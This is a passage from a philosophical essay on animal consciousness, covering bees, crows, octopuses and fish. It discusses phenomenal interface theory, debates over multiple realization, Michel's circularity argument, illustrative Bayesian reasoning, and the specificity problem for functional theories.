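Fitch and colleagues argue that researchers need a well-defined account of the function of consciousness to ask rigorously whether it evolved separately in several groups. In 2025 Klein and Barron proposed such an account, phenomenal interface theory, which starts from a problem that any mobile animal with several needs has to solve.

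A foraging bee has to choose between nectar and pollen, save energy, avoid predators and decide when to go home. The value of each action depends on how hungry she is, what the colony needs and where the action will leave her. She gets the full benefit of a trip only when she returns to the hive. Klein and Barron describe this as a multi-objective decision problem, in which each possible action has a vector, or list, of expected values, one for each need.

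An animal could simplify the problem by giving each need a weight and adding everything up, but this sometimes makes good options impossible to choose. Suppose a bee needs both nectar and pollen, and has three places to go:

| | Nectar | Pollen |
|---|---|---|
| First patch | 10 | 0 |
| Second patch | 0 | 10 |
| Third patch | 4 | 4 |

The third patch is the only one that provides both. But the first or second patch will have a higher total, whatever weights the bee gives to nectar and pollen. If each weight is one half, for example, the totals are 5, 5 and 4. To choose the third patch, the bee must keep the two values separate and compare them in a more complicated way. Klein and Barron call such problems nonlinear.

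Klein and Barron divide the bee's task into estimating the values of possible actions, choosing an action, and learning from the result. The phenomenal interface estimates the values. It takes in sensory information, corrected for the animal's own movement, along with the state of the body and memories of what was good or bad. It converts these into a common framework in which the animal can compare actions. In insects, they identify the interface with the central complex and mushroom bodies working together.

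They think this process explains two features of experience. It gives the animal a point of view by representing the world from the animal's position, and it marks things in that world as good or bad for the animal. The framework doesn't have to be a detailed three-dimensional picture, and the animal doesn't have to think about itself.

Unlike the bee experiments, the theory gives a reason to treat similar behaviour differently depending on what produces it. *C. elegans* also adjusts its response to food after it has eaten. Klein and Barron think it does this through separate drives that inhibit one another, not by converting the drives into a common framework, so they do not count it as conscious. They exclude room-cleaning robots for a similar reason, even though such robots move around, locate themselves and map their surroundings.

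This also suggests a better version of the heat experiment, in which bees would face a choice like the one between the three patches. Their choices between hot and unheated feeders fit a single weighted sum, which on Klein and Barron's account does not require a phenomenal interface. No fixed weighted sum could lead a bee to the third patch. Even if a bee solved this problem, researchers would have to look inside its brain to find out whether it used a common framework or some shortcut.

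The theory does not explain why any of this should come with experience, as Klein and Barron acknowledge. They assume that activity in certain structures is enough for consciousness and then try to describe what those structures do, much as the geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan worked out how genes are linked on chromosomes without knowing how chromosomes carried heredity. But Morgan could check his predictions against the traits that offspring inherited, and nobody can check in a similar way whether an animal with a phenomenal interface is conscious. Someone who rejected Barron and Klein's first premise in 2016 therefore has no new reason to accept it.

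Klein and Barron also leave the central process unspecified, describing it as a particular transformation, π, that nobody has yet identified. On their account, a system is conscious if it carries out π, and merely solving the same problems in another way is not enough. They expect π to be correctly described as information processing, which would mean something non-biological could carry it out, but they leave open whether any existing system does.

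### What depends on the answer

Overgaard (2021) observes in *Insect Consciousness* that researchers have no empirical method for settling whether insects are conscious, and that theories disagree about whether consciousness needs particular physical structures. Both problems also apply to crows and octopuses to some extent, but insects are the hardest case because either answer would conflict with widely held views.

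If bees are conscious, consciousness doesn't require any part of a vertebrate brain, and a brain with about 1/86,000 as many neurons as a human brain can be enough. Many of the abilities that set people apart, such as language and long-term planning, would have little to do with whether a creature has experiences. Consciousness might also arise in systems as small as the fruit fly brain. Researchers have already simulated that brain on a computer, and if simulations can be conscious, that simulation might be conscious too.

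Bees combine information from several senses, learn what is good and bad for them, weigh harm against reward and choose what to do. If bees are not conscious, then these functions are not sufficient for consciousness, though some people have thought they are. Someone who still holds that consciousness depends on functions would have to name a further function that bees lack, or describe the familiar ones in more detail. The three-level model of pain is an attempt to do this. Alternatively, consciousness may depend on something about the tissue or the circuits as well as on functions.

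Klein and Barron argued in 2016 that insects and humans must share the capacity for experience because their brains do fundamentally the same type of processing. Whether that is true depends on how finely one describes the processing. A broad description, such as mapping the surroundings and choosing where to go, fits a cleaning robot as well as a bee, while a detailed description of a bee's circuits doesn't fit a person's. Klein and Barron need a description precise enough to exclude the robot and the worm but general enough to include both the bee and the person. They can't show that such a description exists until someone works out which processing experience depends on.

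## Whether different brains produce the same mental state

When Klein and Barron say that bees and people share the capacity for experience, they claim that very different brains can produce the same kind of mental state. This would be a case of multiple realization if the physical things that fill the state's role in each brain differ in relevant ways. Multiple realizability is the weaker claim that this could happen, even if it never has. A conscious emulation of a human brain is at most a possible case, so people who want actual cases look to animals.

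### Putnam's octopus

The dispute began with the identity theory, which holds that each type of mental state is a type of brain state. Pain, for example, might be the firing of C-fibres. In *The nature of mental states*, first published in 1967, Putnam (1975) pointed out that the theory's supporters would have to find a physical and chemical state that occurs in every mammal, reptile and mollusc in pain, and that could not occur in any creature incapable of pain.

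Putnam accepted that evolution might always produce the same physical basis for pain, just as octopuses and mammals evolved nearly identical eye structures from different kinds of cells. But identity theorists claim that every mental state has the same physical basis in all species, so a single exception would refute them. Putnam thought hunger was very probably an exception, because mammals and octopuses can both be hungry and he expected the physical state behind their hunger to differ.

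Putnam proposed instead that pain is a functional state of the whole organism. To feel pain, an organism would need something like preferences, an ability to learn from experience, and damage sensors whose signals rank very low among its preferences. He added that no such organism can consist of parts that each have the functional organisation needed for pain, so a swarm of bees would not count as a single organism that feels pain. If each arm of an octopus had that organisation, the octopus as a whole could not feel pain under this rule.

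Putnam's best argument is that we identify hunger in animals by how they behave, and two animals that behave alike probably have a similar functional organisation. Their behaviour is a much weaker reason to think they are alike in physical detail. The argument is convincing for hunger, because we would not call an animal hungry if it never looked for food and eating made no difference to it. It is less convincing for pain. Putnam wrote that octopuses "certainly feel pain" without giving any evidence, and even Crook's later experiments do not settle whether they do.

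### What counts as a different realizer

No two human brains are physically identical, yet nobody concludes that each person has a different realizer of pain. Polger and Shapiro (2017), in *Bird Brains*, therefore count only some physical differences as multiple realization. Levin (2016), in a review of their *Multiple Realization Book*, describes their corkscrew example. A waiter's corkscrew has one hinged lever and another common type has two, so they are different ways of being a corkscrew. Whether a corkscrew is aluminium or steel doesn't count as such a difference, because either type can be made of either metal.

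Their test has four conditions:

| Condition | Corkscrews with one lever and with two |
|---|---|
| The two things belong to the same kind under one classification | Both are corkscrews |
| They belong to different kinds under another classification | One has a single lever and the other has two |
| The features that make them different are among those that make them the same kind | The levers help to pull out the cork |
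| The difference is not just ordinary variation within the kind | It is a difference in design, unlike the choice of metal |

For brains, this means that two animals must have the same mental state but different realizers of it. The differences must also help produce that state and exceed the variation expected among brains that produce it in the same way.

An experiment on ferrets shows how hard it is to establish that different brain structures produce the same mental state. Researchers redirected the visual pathway of newborn ferrets to the auditory cortex, and the animals later responded to light as if they saw it. This looks like vision produced by a different brain structure. However, the rewired ferrets were worse than normal ferrets at telling visual stimuli apart, so their vision was not quite the same. Levin writes that Polger and Shapiro also report that the ferrets' vision was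 closer to normal the more the cells in their auditory cortex had reorganized to resemble visual cortex. An identity theorist would expect this correlation between ability and structure.

Mallatt and Feinberg offer a more convincing case, although it concerns a behaviour and not a mental state. Squid and fish both escape danger using nerve fibres that carry signals very quickly. The speed of a signal depends on the fibre's properties:

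speed ∝ (1/Cₘ) × √(d / (4 × Rₘ × Rᵢ))

Here d is the fibre's diameter, Cₘ is the membrane's capacitance (its ability to store charge), and Rₘ and Rᵢ are the electrical resistances of the membrane and the fibre's interior. The squid's fibres are 1 to 1.5 mm wide and the fish's are 0.04 to 0.09 mm wide, so the squid's signals would travel roughly three to six times as fast if the fibres were otherwise the same. Fish rely more on myelin, a coating that speeds up the signal by changing the membrane's electrical properties.

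The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa calls this kind of case multiple realization by compensatory differences, because a change in one property makes up for a change in another. Polger and Shapiro deny that a similar example from physics, a short thin wire and a long thick one with the same electrical resistance, is multiple realization. In their view, both wires resist the current in the same way. The four conditions do not settle whether a wide bare fibre and a narrow coated one are two designs or two versions of one design.

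### Applying the test to birds and mammals

Polger and Shapiro apply their test to hearing rather than consciousness. Birds and mammals hear similarly, but mammals process sound in layered tissue and birds in clusters. They doubt that any part of bird psychology is exactly like ours, but they grant for the sake of argument that the abilities are the same. They deny that the two kinds of tissue differ in a way that matters.

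Polger and Shapiro rely on the work of Harvey Karten, who began mapping the circuits of bird brains in the 1960s. According to Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025), he found that regions thought to control only reflexive movements had circuits resembling those of the neocortex. Karten concluded that similar cells, connected in similar ways, perform similar or identical computations in birds and mammals. Polger and Shapiro infer that it makes no relevant difference whether the cells lie in layers or clusters, and that birds and mammals hear by the same kind of neural process.

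Mallatt and Feinberg reach the opposite conclusion about a wider set of abilities, including problem-solving, memory and conscious perception. They accept that birds and mammals share a basic circuit in which one kind of neuron receives input, another processes it within the forebrain, and a third sends output. But they consider this circuit too simple to explain the shared abilities, since it is little more than a reflex arc. Lampreys, jawless fish with tiny brains, have the same circuit but lack the higher abilities.

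Mallatt and Feinberg find differences in the detailed connections. In birds, the neurons in the middle of the circuit send more extensive feedback to the other two kinds. Input neurons in the bird's large forebrain ridge also connect directly to the striatum, which helps prepare movements.

| Condition | Polger and Shapiro on hearing | Mallatt and Feinberg on higher abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Same ability | Yes, provisionally | Yes |
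| Different realizers | No, the cells and circuits are of the same kind | Yes, at many levels |
| The difference helps to produce the ability | No, the layout is irrelevant | It could |
| More than ordinary variation | No | Probably |

The lamprey is good evidence that the three-neuron circuit is not enough for the higher abilities. It does not show that birds and mammals produce those abilities differently, because both could have evolved similar larger networks from that circuit. Their shared pattern of hubs suggests that they did so to some extent.

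Mallatt and Feinberg's case therefore depends on the extra feedback and the connection to the striatum, and they say only that these could matter. Researchers could test the connection by blocking it in a bird. If the bird lost an ability that mammals produce by another route, the connection would meet the test's requirement that a difference help to produce a shared ability. If the bird carried on as before, the connection would look more like the choice between aluminium and steel.

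The two sides also treat ancestry differently. Polger and Shapiro cited evidence that birds and mammals inherited their circuits from a common ancestor. Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025) reports newer findings that the structures and circuits evolved separately. *Avian pallial circuits and cognition* (Güntürkün, von Eugen and colleagues, 2021) takes a middle position, that both groups started with inherited circuits and then evolved similar properties from them.

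Mallatt and Feinberg count separate evolution in favour of multiple realization, but a circuit's origin does not determine what kind of circuit it is. Two inventors who independently come up with the double-lever corkscrew have invented the same design. Likewise, birds and mammals would have the same realizer if they had separately evolved the same circuit.

### How finely to compare minds and brains

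Bechtel and Mundale (1997), in *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, argue that multiple realization seems common because philosophers describe minds coarsely and brains finely. If hunger is whatever makes an animal seek food, an octopus and a human can both have it. Their brains differ in many fine details, so one mental state seems to have two realizers. But if we describe hunger in equally fine detail, including which foods the animal seeks and how, octopus hunger differs from human hunger too. If we describe both hunger and brains coarsely, the two species may match in both.

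They also point out that neuroscientists routinely look for the same areas in different brains. Korbinian Brodmann, who published a well-known map of the human cortex in 1909, drew on 55 species and gave areas the same number in each species when he thought they corresponded. Neuroscientists also use function to help decide the boundaries between areas. Multiple realization is harder to find partly because of this method, since researchers who classify brain areas by what they do will tend to put areas that do the same thing in the same class.

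The blog post *What is "the grain problem"?* questions whether we can match the level of detail in this way. We can easily put psychological abilities in order, from vision to colour vision to the three-colour vision that most people have. It is less clear what the corresponding order would be for brains. Birds and mammals illustrate the problem, because they do not simply look less alike as we describe them more finely:

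| What we compare | Birds and mammals |
|---|---|
| Arrangement of tissue | Different: mostly clusters in birds, layers in the mammalian neocortex |
| Network of regions | Similar: specialised modules around connected hubs |
| Basic three-neuron circuit | Same |
| Detailed connections in that circuit | Partly different |
| Classes of neuron | Different, according to Nieder |

Polger and Shapiro base their verdict on the types of neuron and how they connect, while Mallatt and Feinberg emphasise differences in the detailed connections. Neither pair shows that consciousness depends on the features they chose. If consciousness depends instead on the basic circuit or the network of hubs, then crows and humans could be conscious in the same way. Crows would then not be an example of multiple realization, though they would still show that consciousness does not need a neocortex.

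Levin worries that Polger and Shapiro make it too easy for two systems to count as the same. Polger and Shapiro say we cannot assume that a machine with a psychology like ours would have relevantly different processing units. Levin replies that if silicon circuits can count as relevantly like neurons, the similarity is so abstract that the case looks more like multiple realization than identity. Either way, an identity theory this permissive would not rule out a conscious emulation.

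### Splitting a mental state into several

Someone who accepts that two brains differ in ways that matter can still deny that they produce the same mental state. Philosophers call this kind-splitting. For example, sea slugs, mice and humans all have memory, though their nervous systems are very different. Polger and Shapiro reply that memory is several states, such as memory for facts, memory for skills and learned associations, and that not every animal has all of them. Earlier identity theorists split pain in the same way, into human pain, octopus pain and Martian pain.

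Mallatt and Feinberg object that all types of memory belong to one kind, because they all involve storage and recall. They also argue that natural selection would have forced different animals to evolve the same mental states, because the animals had to survive in the same world. But storage and recall are such broad functions that a computer's hard disk performs them too. And natural selection can explain why animals have similar abilities without showing that the same mental states produce those abilities.

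Treating two mental states as different kinds is reasonable when psychologists have independent evidence that they work differently. It is much less convincing when the only reason is that the brains differ, because then no evidence from animals could ever count in favour of multiple realization.

A crow's vision may be very unlike ours, and Seth expects that fish pain, if it exists, is less differentiated than human pain. We could reasonably split vision and pain into different kinds of experience for different species, but this has limited use in the dispute over consciousness, because a crow whose experiences are unlike ours would still be conscious.

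### A few workable designs

If almost any physical arrangement could produce a given mental state, we would have little reason to expect distantly related animals to evolve similar brains. Shapiro argued in 2004 that such animals often did evolve similar brains, because few arrangements work. His mental constraint thesis allows a handful of arrangements to produce the same mental state, but not hundreds or thousands. Mallatt and Feinberg compare this to drilling for oil, where only two types of drill bit are practical because others would cut through the rock too slowly or wear out too soon.

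Energy also limits how brains can be built, because connections between neurons use it and longer connections use more. Computer simulations suggest that the best arrangement is to group neurons into modules, with many connections inside each module and fewer between them. Vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods all have brains like this. Mallatt and Feinberg conclude that more than one kind of physical structure can produce consciousness, but not many can, a view they call constrained multiple realizability.

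Polger and Shapiro call their position a modest identity theory. They say most mental states have the same kind of realizer in different animals, but allow exceptions. Mallatt and Feinberg think "very similar" is not the same as "identical", though they admit this disagreement may be only about words. Both pairs reject the idea that almost anything could realize a mental state.

The evidence that only a few brain designs can produce consciousness is weaker than it looks, because the criteria for choosing which animals to compare already favour the features they share. Mallatt and Feinberg use sensory maps and elaborate learning to decide which animals are conscious. Suppose ten designs for a conscious brain were equally likely. Three lineages that evolved separately would all arrive at the same one only 1 time in 100, so finding that they had would be strong evidence that fewer designs work.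 But if we count animals as conscious only when they have one particular design, the animals we count will all share it, however many designs work.

Shared features that the criteria do not require are better evidence. Modules may be one example, but any large brain might need modules to save energy, whether or not it is conscious.

Evolution also had constraints that engineers do not. These brains all had to be made of neurons, and the animals had to survive at every stage of their evolution. So even if evolution found only a few designs, there may be others that it could not reach. This uncertainty matters more for an entirely new kind of artificial mind than for an emulation, which would copy the organisation of a brain that already supports consciousness.

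### Headless frogs and Michel's circle

Michel thinks that once we accept multiple realization, it is hard to know where to stop. His main example is the decapitated frog that used its other foot to wipe away acid. Physiologists had long known that some vertebrates can live for months without a brain, according to *The curious case of the decapitated frog* (2018). The frogs that Alexander Klein (2016) discusses, in work on the debate that Pflüger began in 1853, had lost all or part of the brain but kept most of the spinal cord. (This is not the Klein who works on insects with Barron.)

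Besides wiping away acid, a brainless frog would swim when dropped in water, and if it was completely underwater it would swim to the surface. When an upside-down jar blocked its way, it swam back down until it could get out of the jar, then came up again.

If a fish can feel pain without a neocortex, perhaps a frog without a brain can feel pain through its spinal cord. Michel extends this reasoning to the paramecium, a single-celled organism that backs away from acid and strong salt solutions. Perhaps it feels pain in some way that nobody has discovered.

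Most people who think fish feel pain would want to exclude the paramecium and the headless frog. They could do so by saying that consciousness requires a brain, but Michel argues that they cannot justify this or any similar requirement without circular reasoning:

1. To show that consciousness requires some feature, we must check whether all conscious creatures have it.
2. To check this, we must know which creatures are conscious.
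3. But which creatures are conscious is what we wanted to find out.

The same problem makes it hard to show that different brain structures can produce pain. We would already need to know that a creature with a brain very different from ours can feel pain. Michel concludes that neither side in the dispute over whether fish feel pain can convince the other, and that we should remain agnostic unless we discover that fish meet a sufficient condition for consciousness.

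Michel traces the problem to the way we define pain. A corkscrew is anything that removes corks, so we can test whether something is a corkscrew by trying it on a bottle. But we define pain mainly by how it feels. If researchers found a functional definition that separated pain from unconscious responses to damage, they could look for that function in fish and in the spinal cords of frogs. Michel doesn't think they have one yet.

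His argument shows that we cannot prove what consciousness requires, but we rarely need proof to learn something. The second step assumes that we must know which creatures are conscious, when reasonable degrees of confidence may be enough. We can be nearly certain that other people are conscious, fairly confident about monkeys and very doubtful about a frog's spinal cord. New evidence can raise or lower our confidence without making us certain. The harder problem is finding evidence that is more likely if one side is right than if the other is.

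### An illustrative calculation

The crow experiment shows how this can go wrong. One hypothesis is that consciousness requires a cortex. The other is that certain functions are enough for consciousness, and that crows have them. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

Suppose that if the functions are enough, there is a 90% chance of getting the crow results. Now suppose that if consciousness requires a cortex, the chance is also 90%, because crows could detect and remember the squares unconsciously. Bayes' rule then gives:

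new odds = old odds × (0.9 ÷ 0.9) = old odds

Whether you started out thinking there was a 50% chance or a 10% chance that the functions were enough, your estimate should stay the same. Recording from more crows would not help decide between the two hypotheses, because both would predict the new results equally well.

To break the tie, we need a result that is more likely under one hypothesis than the other. Researchers could look for one by repeating, with crows, the experiment in which monkeys and people learned to look away from a long cue but not from a very short one. If the functions are enough for consciousness, we might put the chance that crows would show the same difference at 80%. If crows perceive everything unconsciously, both cues should draw their attention to the wrong side, so we might put that chance at 20%.

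If the probability that the functions are enough starts at 50%, seeing the switch would multiply the odds by 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4 and raise the probability to 80%. If the crows showed no switch, it would fall to 20%.

Someone who thinks consciousness requires a cortex could reply that crows might learn to look away from the long cue unconsciously. If that is just as likely, the result again favors neither view. But they would have to explain why crows can do this unconsciously when people apparently cannot. They should also make that prediction before the experiment, because a hypothesis that can fit either result gains no support from the one that occurs.

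Breaking this tie would still not show that functions are enough. Consciousness might require a certain kind of circuit that both the neocortex and the bird pallium have. Suppose we start with three equally likely hypotheses and then see the switch in crows:

| Hypothesis | Probability before | Chance of the switch | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness requires a cortex | 33% | 20% | 11% |
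| It requires certain circuits, which crows have | 33% | 80% | 44% |
| The functions are enough | 33% | 80% | 44% |

The result would be strong evidence against the view that consciousness requires a cortex, but it would not help us decide whether consciousness depends on particular circuits or on the functions they perform. Deciding that would require an animal that performs the same functions with different circuits. An octopus might qualify, but only if its perceptual circuits differ from ours in the relevant way.

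### The reply from simplicity

If the evidence supports both hypotheses equally, our conclusion depends on how likely each was to begin with. The best reply to Michel is that we should not treat them as equally likely at the start, because when two creatures behave in the same way, it is simpler to suppose that the behaviour has the same cause in both. Michel himself accepts this as a reason to attribute pain to animals, unless we have a good reason not to.

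The argument for crows is that a monkey reports a faint light because it sees the light, and a crow probably does so for the same reason. If consciousness requires a cortex, an unconscious process in the crow must produce the same kind of report and similar neural activity. That is possible, but it requires two explanations when one would be enough. Someone who thought this made the functional hypothesis twice as likely as the structural one would start by giving it a 67% probability. Evidence that both hypotheses predict equally well would not change that probability.

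Victor Duran-Le Peuch includes this kind of inference to the best explanation among the arguments that fail to settle whether fish are sentient. One difficulty is that the other side can also appeal to simplicity, since having only one kind of tissue produce consciousness is simpler. Another is that a headless frog also behaves as if it is in pain, so an argument based only on behaviour would support the conclusion that its spinal cord is conscious.

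The argument is stronger when it includes similarities in the brain as well as in behaviour. A headless frog wipes away acid much as a person would, but its spinal cord has little else in common with a human brain. Crows resemble monkeys in what they can report, in how long their neural activity takes to start matching those reports, and in how the regions of their forebrain connect. The more similarities there are, the less plausible it is that an entirely different, unconscious process produces them all, so we have reason to take consciousness more seriously in crows than in headless frogs, even without proof of what consciousness requires. However, some of these similarities are in the circuits, so they are not evidence that the same functions would produce consciousness in a brain with different wiring.

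## Which functions might be needed: integration, selection and valuation

If crows and people are conscious because their brains perform the same functions, we need to identify those functions. Most proposals include some version of three functions. Integration combines information, selection lets some of it control behaviour and reach the rest of the brain, and valuation marks things as good or bad. Described this loosely, the functions occur in almost any nervous system and in a lot of software. To find out whether consciousness depends on them, we need definitions that an animal could fail to meet.

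### Defining the functions

A brain integrates two pieces of information when it forms a state that depends on their combination and uses that state to learn or act. Responding to each piece separately doesn't count. Suppose an animal finds food under a red square and a blue circle, but not under a red circle or a blue square. It could give each colour and each shape a score and add them up, but this can't work, because both pairs of objects contain the same colours and shapes:

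(red + square) + (blue + circle) = (red + circle) + (blue + square)

Since the rewarded pair of objects and the unrewarded pair have the same total, the animal can't score both rewarded objects above both unrewarded ones. It has to learn about the combinations. Brains can also integrate information across time. Trace conditioning, for example, requires some record of the first event to last until the second.

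Selection has two parts. One piece of information takes priority over others in controlling what the animal does, and it becomes available to many other systems, such as memory and planning. The first can happen without the second, as when a reflex interrupts feeding but leaves nothing in memory. Workspace theory combines the two parts. Zacks and Jablonka (2023), in *The evolutionary origins of the Global Neuronal Workspace in vertebrates*, explain that most workspace neurons are inhibited at any moment, and the few active ones determine what the animal is conscious of. To test for this kind of selection, researchers can look for a sudden switch from one content to another, then check whether several systems can use the selected content.

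Valuation lets an animal compare unlike things as good or bad, given its current needs. *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?* (Brown and Birch, 2025) describes an experiment in which Balasko and Cabanac made thirsty rats cross a tunnel to reach a sweetened drink. The rats drank a little more with each increase in the tunnel's temperature or the drink's sweetness. The pattern was regular enough to predict how much a rat would drink at a new combination of temperature and sweetness. Cabanac proposed that rats convert cold and sweetness into a common currency of pleasant and unpleasant feeling.

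Some behaviour balances costs and benefits without valuation. Parasitoid wasps, which lay their eggs in other insects, must eventually leave one patch of hosts to look for another. In some species, the chance that a wasp leaves depends on how many hosts she has met there. This rule evolved to balance the costs and benefits of leaving, so she doesn't need to compare patches.

The common scale also need not be a single number, since Klein and Barron's theory uses lists of values.

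### What fills each role

The ratings in this table concern the evidence that a brain part does the job, not the evidence that the animal is conscious.

| | Integration | Selection | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | Association areas of the neocortex (well supported) | Prefrontal, parietal and cingulate hubs (well supported) | Brainstem, hypothalamus, basal ganglia, amygdala and orbitofrontal cortex (well supported) |
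| Birds | Mesopallium and nidopallium, including the NCL (well supported) | NCL and other hubs (tentative) | Brainstem, hypothalamus and basal ganglia (tentative) |
| Octopuses | Vertical and frontal lobes (tentative) | Unknown | Unknown, possibly the vertical lobe |
| Insects | Mushroom bodies and central complex (well supported) | Central complex for choosing actions (tentative); availability to many systems unknown | Mushroom bodies (well supported) |

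The insect entries are based partly on experiments that damaged or imaged the mushroom bodies. According to *Interpreting insect behavior through the lens of executive functions*, these experiments show that insects need the mushroom bodies to link stimuli with rewards and to change their behaviour flexibly. Events can also temporarily change an insect's valuations. Chittka and colleagues report that bees respond more warily to an ambiguous signal after a simulated predator attack, and more positively after an unexpected reward.

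The valuation entry for birds is inferred from anatomy. Zacks and Jablonka report that all vertebrates share value centres in the brainstem and hypothalamus, which monitor states such as hunger and temperature. Crows and people therefore inherited many of the same brain structures for valuation. Insects are a more useful comparison because they assign value using the mushroom bodies, which vertebrates lack.

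### Which functions work without awareness

If people can perform a function on a stimulus without being aware of the stimulus, then performing that function is not enough to make a stimulus conscious. But the people in experiments on this are awake and conscious of other things. The experiments can therefore show what makes the difference between a seen and an unseen light, but they are weaker evidence about what makes a creature able to experience anything.

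#### Integration

Much integration is unconscious. Brown and Birch mention the early processing of signals from the retina and the cerebellum's control of posture, both of which combine a lot of information. More demanding kinds of integration might still require awareness.

Trace conditioning, which is learning to associate two stimuli separated by a gap in time, is the best-known candidate. In experiments that Birch reviews in *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, Clark and Squire played people a tone and blew a puff of air at one eye. People who were too distracted to notice how the two were related still learned the association if the tone and the puff overlapped, but not if a one-second gap separated them. People who noticed the relation could learn it in both cases.

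Two other teams confirmed that people need awareness to learn across the gap between stimuli. But one of them could not confirm that people learn equally well without awareness when the stimuli overlap. Some critics think people cannot learn any such association unconsciously. Fitch and colleagues also mention research by Skora and colleagues that supports a link between consciousness and fairly limited kinds of learning.

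If the critics are right, trace conditioning is not special in requiring awareness, and the human evidence becomes harder to apply to animals. Roundworms and severed rat spinal cords can learn to avoid harmful things. Either they are conscious, or learning that requires awareness in people can happen without it in other systems. In the second case, trace conditioning in a bee could also happen without awareness.

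It is also unclear what the distracted people lacked. They may have heard the tone clearly and failed only to work out that it predicted the puff. Their failure would then be evidence about access to a fact, and much less about phenomenal consciousness.

The evidence on whether the brain can combine senses without consciousness is just as unsettled. In the McGurk effect, seeing a speaker's lips changes which syllable people hear. Palmer and Ramsey used flash suppression to keep people from consciously seeing the lips, and the effect disappeared. Scott and colleagues later reported that people could learn to associate a sound with an image while unaware of both. The sounds were spoken names, and the researchers excluded anyone who reported hearing a name. Birch points out that some of the remaining people may have consciously heard a sound without recognising it as a name.

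#### Selection

People with blindsight can move their eyes towards targets they say they cannot see, and they do better than chance when asked to guess what is there. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey worked with a monkey called Helen after surgeons had removed her visual cortex. Fitch and colleagues recount that vision still guided much of her behaviour. If we believe what human patients tell us, a stimulus can gain control of an action without becoming conscious.

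An experiment by Travers, Frith and Shea suggests a limit to what unconscious stimuli can do. The researchers briefly showed people arrowheads pointing left or right, then a target on one side of the screen. On some trials they masked the arrowheads by showing another image straight afterwards, so that people did not see them. The arrowheads biased people towards responding on the side they pointed to, whether or not people saw them.

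But the target did not always appear on that side. People who saw the arrowheads learned which side to expect, and when the experimenters reversed the pattern, they adapted within 100 trials. People who did not see the arrowheads failed to adapt. They also showed no sign of relying less on an arrowhead after it began to predict the target's side less accurately. People might still learn unconsciously, but more slowly, over thousands of trials.

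This is roughly what workspace theory predicts, because the unseen arrowheads affected movement but apparently did not reach the systems that track how useful they were. It is much harder to show that reaching many systems is what makes a stimulus conscious. Researchers usually find out what people experience by asking them, and verbal report is one of the systems that the workspace supplies. People could report anything that reached all of these systems, so we should not expect anyone to sincerely deny experiencing it. They could not report experiences outside the workspace, if there are any. Philosophers have long debated this possibility, which they call "overflow".

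#### Valuation

Several theories link valuation to consciousness. *Consciousness at sea* describes the view that pleasure and pain evolved as a common currency for choosing between actions, and *The value of consciousness* proposes that feelings evolved as signals of what is good or bad for an animal, which it can use to learn and make decisions. Both are plausible accounts of why feelings might be useful. But according to *How to Live in the Moment*, evolutionary reasoning alone cannot adequately test what consciousness does, and the main evidence will have to come from experiments.

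The obvious experiment would test whether people can weigh a reward against a harm without consciously feeling either. Brown and Birch are not sure that anyone has tried this. Researchers have no reliable way to tell felt emotions from unfelt ones, and some doubt that unfelt emotions exist. Sinmez and colleagues note that Cabanac's idea offers an explanation of how animals choose but does not show that every such choice involves conscious pleasure.

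Simple trade-offs seem to need very few neurons, since the roundworm *C. elegans* makes them with only 302. It will cross a harmful barrier of copper ions or fructose to reach diacetyl, a chemical whose smell usually signals food. The worms are more likely to cross if the smell is stronger, the barrier is weaker, or they have not eaten for a few hours. Anyone who doubts that *C. elegans* is conscious also has to doubt that making this kind of trade-off is enough for consciousness.

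Brown and Birch respond that the details of a trade-off matter, including the circuits that produce it. Hermit crabs, for example, weigh the quality of the shell, the strength of an electric shock and the smell of a predator. Considering these details is a sensible way to refine the marker, but it makes valuation by itself a less convincing explanation of consciousness, because consciousness would then depend on how a brain values things. Nobody has yet shown which way of valuing things produces feeling.

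In a commentary on sentience in crabs and their relatives, Simon Brown suggests that pain in people may make it harder to consider other needs, because it captures attention. He doubts that even humans experience their different motivations in a common currency.

### The specificity problem

None of the three functions is clearly sufficient for consciousness on its own. Someone who thinks consciousness depends on functions could reply that it requires all three together, in a sufficiently demanding form, but it is difficult to say how demanding that form must be.

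A simple heating controller could combine the temperature with the time of day, weigh warmth against the price of electricity, and send one chosen setting to the boiler, a display and a log. On a loose description, it performs integration, valuation and selection, yet hardly anyone would call it conscious. If we instead describe these functions as they occur in people, where the selected information reaches systems for planning, reasoning and verbal report, no other animal qualifies.

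Shevlin named this difficulty the specificity problem in *Non-human consciousness and the specificity problem* (2021). It arises because the human evidence fits descriptions at many levels of detail. In *A credence-based theory-heavy approach to non-human consciousness* (2024), de Weerd quotes a book by Stanislas Dehaene, one of the main developers of workspace theory, which says both that consciousness is "just brain-wide information sharing" and that "the capacity to report is a key feature of a conscious state". Healthy adults have both abilities, so we cannot learn from them whether an animal that shares information across its brain but cannot report would be conscious.

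Birch, following the philosopher Peter Carruthers, asks how much of the human network a person could lose and still be conscious. People who lose the ability to speak might still be conscious, and so might people who also lose the ability to think about other minds. Workspace theory doesn't specify how much of the network is needed, and trying to work this out leads back to Michel's circle, because we would first need to know which animals and brain-damaged people are conscious.

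### Proposed ways out

We could simply choose how specifically to describe the required functions. A conservative requires everything found in humans until there is evidence that some of it is unnecessary, while a liberal accepts the most general description. Shevlin rejects both positions, mainly because the first excludes animals that seem conscious and the second includes systems that don't. De Weerd makes the better objection that workspace theory implies neither position, so both just assume an answer.

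#### Spreading the bets

De Weerd proposes instead using several versions of a theory at once. Meeting a detailed, human-like version is strong evidence that an animal is conscious, while meeting only a very general version is weak evidence. We can put numbers on this by dividing our confidence between the versions. Suppose workspace theory is true and exactly one of these versions is right. The percentages are invented.

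| What consciousness requires | Chance that this is right | Simple nervous system | Animal with a workspace but no language | Human adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any sharing of information between brain systems | 10% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A workspace with hubs and ignition | 60% | No | Yes | Yes |
| The full human network, including verbal report | 30% | No | No | Yes |
| Chance that the system is conscious | | 10% | 70% | 100% |

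This lets us say something about animals without first settling which version is right. But the 70% for the animal with a workspace depends on the 10% and 60% we chose for the first two rows. Observations of healthy adults can't correct those figures, because healthy adults meet all three requirements. Unusual human cases might help. For example, if people who temporarily lost all language could later describe what they experienced during that time, the third version would become less likely. De Weerd accepts that setting the likelihoods is an unsolved problem.

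#### Birch's approach with minimal theory

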